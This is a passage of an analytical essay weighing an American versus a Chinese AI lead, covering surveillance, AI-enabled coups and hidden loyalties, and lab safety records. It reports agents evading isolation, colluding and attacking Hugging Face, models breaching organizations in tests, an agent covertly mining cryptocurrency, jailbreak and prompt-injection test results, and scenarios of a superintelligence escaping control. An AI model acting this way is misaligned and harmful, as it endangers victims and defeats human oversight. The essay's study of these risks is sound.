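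Doubts about who would control the machines are more serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves worry that hackers or insiders could take over an automated army. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with robots would no longer fear a mutiny, but would have to fear every engineer who could change the robots' orders. Even so, a coup might not end the dictatorship, because a successful plotter would inherit the same army and police and might have no reason to give them up.

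### Surveillance in Xinjiang and abroad

Xinjiang, the region in northwestern China where most Uyghurs live, offers the best evidence of how the Communist Party uses such tools. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and official records to pick out people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the system and found that it treated people as suspicious for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or not mixing with neighbors.

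In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked internal bulletin about the system. According to the bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications, and Beijing describes the camps as vocational centers.

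The system still needed many officers to question everyone it flagged and many guards to run the camps. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017. Chinese state media reported that more than a million officials had been paired with local families, whom they visited and often stayed with. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make this kind of repression cheaper and more pervasive, which seems likely. But Xinjiang is much better evidence that the Party would use AI for repression than that AI can replace the people who carry it out.

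Some evidence suggests that the technology works. Martin Beraja and three other economists found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. In a separate study of exports, they found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States.

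American companies sell surveillance technology too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. These sales can help a foreign ruler stay in power, but they don't put him under Beijing's command.

### Lasting at home and ruling abroad

A Chinese dictatorship that lasted for centuries would be a disaster for China's people, and it would be a different disaster if it also ruled other countries. An American lead does much less to prevent a lasting dictatorship within China than to prevent its rule over other countries, because the Party can automate its police without better AI than the Americans have. It needs AI that can watch and outwit its own citizens, and models six to eight months behind the frontier may soon be good enough for that.

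Chip controls could delay this, since monitoring 1.4 billion people takes a lot of computing power. But unless the United States used its lead to overthrow the Party, a sixth of humanity could end up under a permanent dictatorship whoever won the race. An outcome, however terrible, that is equally likely whichever country wins adds nothing to *D*.

Some critics also call Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies nationalist. They argue that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States has since invaded several countries, including Iraq and Afghanistan.

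That record is only partly reassuring. China has built military bases on disputed reefs, and in 2020 it imposed a security law that ended most political opposition in Hong Kong. It also claims Taiwan, whose 23 million people elect their own government. China may have avoided wars partly because it expected to lose them, in which case a large lead in AI would remove one of its reasons for restraint. A large American lead would also remove a reason for the United States to show restraint.

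A dictatorship might also come to dominate other countries by growing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can build more automated factories. If a country uses 75% of its factories for this, and each takes two years to build another, its stock grows by 75% every two years and about sixteenfold in a decade. At 50%, it grows less than eightfold. An authoritarian government may find it easier to make its citizens put off consumption, or to ignore environmental damage, so it could finish the decade with twice as much industry as a democracy that started with the same amount.

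A small head start could matter even more if growth itself kept speeding up. In another of their examples, the size of an economy is *e* raised to the power *t*², where *t* is time in arbitrary units. A country that is one unit of time ahead on this path is larger than its rival by a factor of

*R* = *e*^(2*t* + 1)

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. With steady growth, *R* would never change. No economy could follow such a path for long, but the example shows how two countries with the same technology could still drift very far apart.

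Even a country with twice its rivals' industry would have to reckon with their nuclear weapons. AI might also help weaker countries protect themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty in a way that each could verify, which is not possible with human armies. The fear that China would rule other countries therefore depends on a long and widening lead, but the fear of permanent dictatorship within China does not.

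### Abuse of an American monopoly

An American lead is much better than a Chinese one only if Americans can still control whoever holds it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how that could fail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might seize power even in an established democracy. They identify three main dangers:

- AI replaces many officials and soldiers and obeys the person at the top. A head of government who wanted to ignore a court or an election would no longer need thousands of people to go along with it.
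- Somebody builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the government or the army later comes to rely on.
- A few people, perhaps inside one company, get sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most powerful systems. Wider access conflicts with some plans for winning the race. A Manhattan Project for AGI, as the congressional commission proposed, would put fewer people in control of the best American AI. Competition among American companies gives the public some protection, because no company has capabilities the others lack.

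A minor incident in May 2025 showed how easily an insider can change a widely used model. For several hours, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions. Users noticed at once because the change was clumsy, but a competent plotter would build in a loyalty that stayed hidden until it was useful.

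*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that very rapid progress could severely erode the checks between companies and between branches of government. Trump, however, said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Relying on that guardrail alone would leave Americans dependent on one person's character, which is what people fear about a dictatorship.

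Democracies already use some of the same tools as dictatorships. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including the platform in Xinjiang, license plate readers in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found the same features in both, such as police use of data collected for other purposes and human checks that users ignored. They chose not to compare the systems' scale or impact, so their study doesn't show that a British van does as much harm as the Xinjiang platform.

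Their Dutch case is a good example of what democratic institutions can do. Amsterdam built a system to spot welfare applications that needed investigation, tested it for bias, and dropped it when a trial produced biased results. Uyghurs had no similar way to remove the platform in Xinjiang. Freedom House, an American organization that has long relied on US government money, scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Its 2025 report gave the United States 84, down from 94 in 2010, and gave China 9.

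Democratic correction can be slow, though. The National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk for over a decade before Edward Snowden exposed the program in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled it illegal in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. Two years is fairly quick for a court and a legislature, but they might act too late if a president or a company could use AI to escape their control within months.

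Racing could therefore lower *D* while trying to secure the better outcome. Suppose a Chinese lead has a 50% chance of ending in lasting tyranny over much of the world and an American lead has a 10% chance. If racing raises the chance of an American lead from 60% to 80%, the overall chance of tyranny falls from 26% to 18%. But if the secrecy and concentration of a race also double the chance of tyranny under an American lead to 20%, the overall chance returns to 26%. The figures are invented, but they show that someone who greatly prefers American leadership still has a strong reason to want courts, Congress and outside inspectors involved.

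### The safety records of the laboratories

The best American models are clearly better than Chinese ones at refusing dangerous requests. In CAISI's jailbreak test, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working on, and agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American models did.

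Most of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove whatever safeguards they have. The same is true of the open-weight models that some American companies publish.

American companies generally disclose more as well. Few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results by 2025, and Anthropic notes that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Some may test more than they publish, because Chinese regulators require checks before release, though these mostly cover political and social content.

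A company's nationality only roughly predicts these practices. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI risks, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got grades in the C range. Meta and xAI were in the D range with the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. By this measure, an American lead held by Meta might be little safer than a Chinese one.

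American laboratories have a worse public record than Chinese ones on controlling their own agents. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026, that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

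Chinese agents have misbehaved too. Researchers connected with Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. There appears to be no public report of a Chinese laboratory's agents carrying out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Chinese agents may be less capable of such an attack, or their makers may not have disclosed one.

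The American incidents became public because a victim, the companies and outside investigators all published what they knew. That openness is an advantage, since other developers can learn from it. But it doesn't make the agents easier to control, and an American lead means the most capable agents are American. The safety records are a decent argument for preferring careful American companies to careless Chinese ones, but they don't justify confidence that an American laboratory could control a superintelligence.

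### How other countries see the two

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and their governments mostly avoid choosing between the two. In 2024 more than 120 countries co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, and more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. But governments risk almost nothing by co-sponsoring a resolution, so these numbers are weak evidence of what they would do if they had to pick one side.

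Opinion surveys give different results depending on the question. In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries about regulating AI. Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, businesspeople and others in Southeast Asia about the region's choice between the US and China. The Alliance of Democracies, founded by a former head of NATO, asks people around the world for their overall view of each country.

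| Survey in 2025 | Question, in paraphrase | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 25 countries | Do you trust this country to regulate the use of AI effectively? | 37% do | 27% do |
| ISEAS, Southeast Asia | If ASEAN, the regional bloc, had to align with one rival, which should it choose? | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Alliance of Democracies, 100 countries | Is your view of this country positive or negative? | 5 points more negative than positive | 14 points more positive than negative |

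Pew's figures are medians across countries. In the same survey, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, more than trusted either superpower. Pew surveyed the United States and many of its allies but not China, which probably raised the American figure.

Answers to the broader questions are less favorable to the United States and can change quickly. A narrow majority in the ISEAS survey had preferred China in 2024. The Alliance of Democracies, also in 2024, had found views of the United States to be 22 points more positive than negative. It ran its 2025 survey just after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world. Such answers may have more to do with trade than with AI.

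None of these surveys asked people which country they would rather have dominate them. Someone can distrust American regulation and still greatly prefer American dominance to Chinese. But the results count against the assumption that other countries would see an American victory as their own. Many of them would probably want a say in how the winner used its power.

### If nobody controls the result

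Comparing American and Chinese leadership assumes that the leading country would control its AI. Rendall and colleagues write that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch". Its makers' political system would then no longer matter, because neither courts nor the Communist Party could give it orders. The escaped system might not even stay on its makers' side. Lukas Gloor, whom they quote, imagines one sending copies of its source code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world.

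A permanent dictatorship and a loss of control over AI are partly incompatible outcomes. A dictator can rely on an automated army for centuries only if someone has learned to make AI reliably obedient, and otherwise is in as much danger as everyone else.

If *u* is the chance that the leading country's superintelligence escapes control, and it is the same for both countries, the difference that nationality makes falls from *D* to

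(1 − *u*) × *D*

Nearly all of the difference remains if *u* is 10%, but only a fifth remains if *u* is 80%. The leader's nationality would matter somewhat more if one country's laboratories were much less likely than the other's to lose control. But once a system had escaped, it would make no difference which country had built it.
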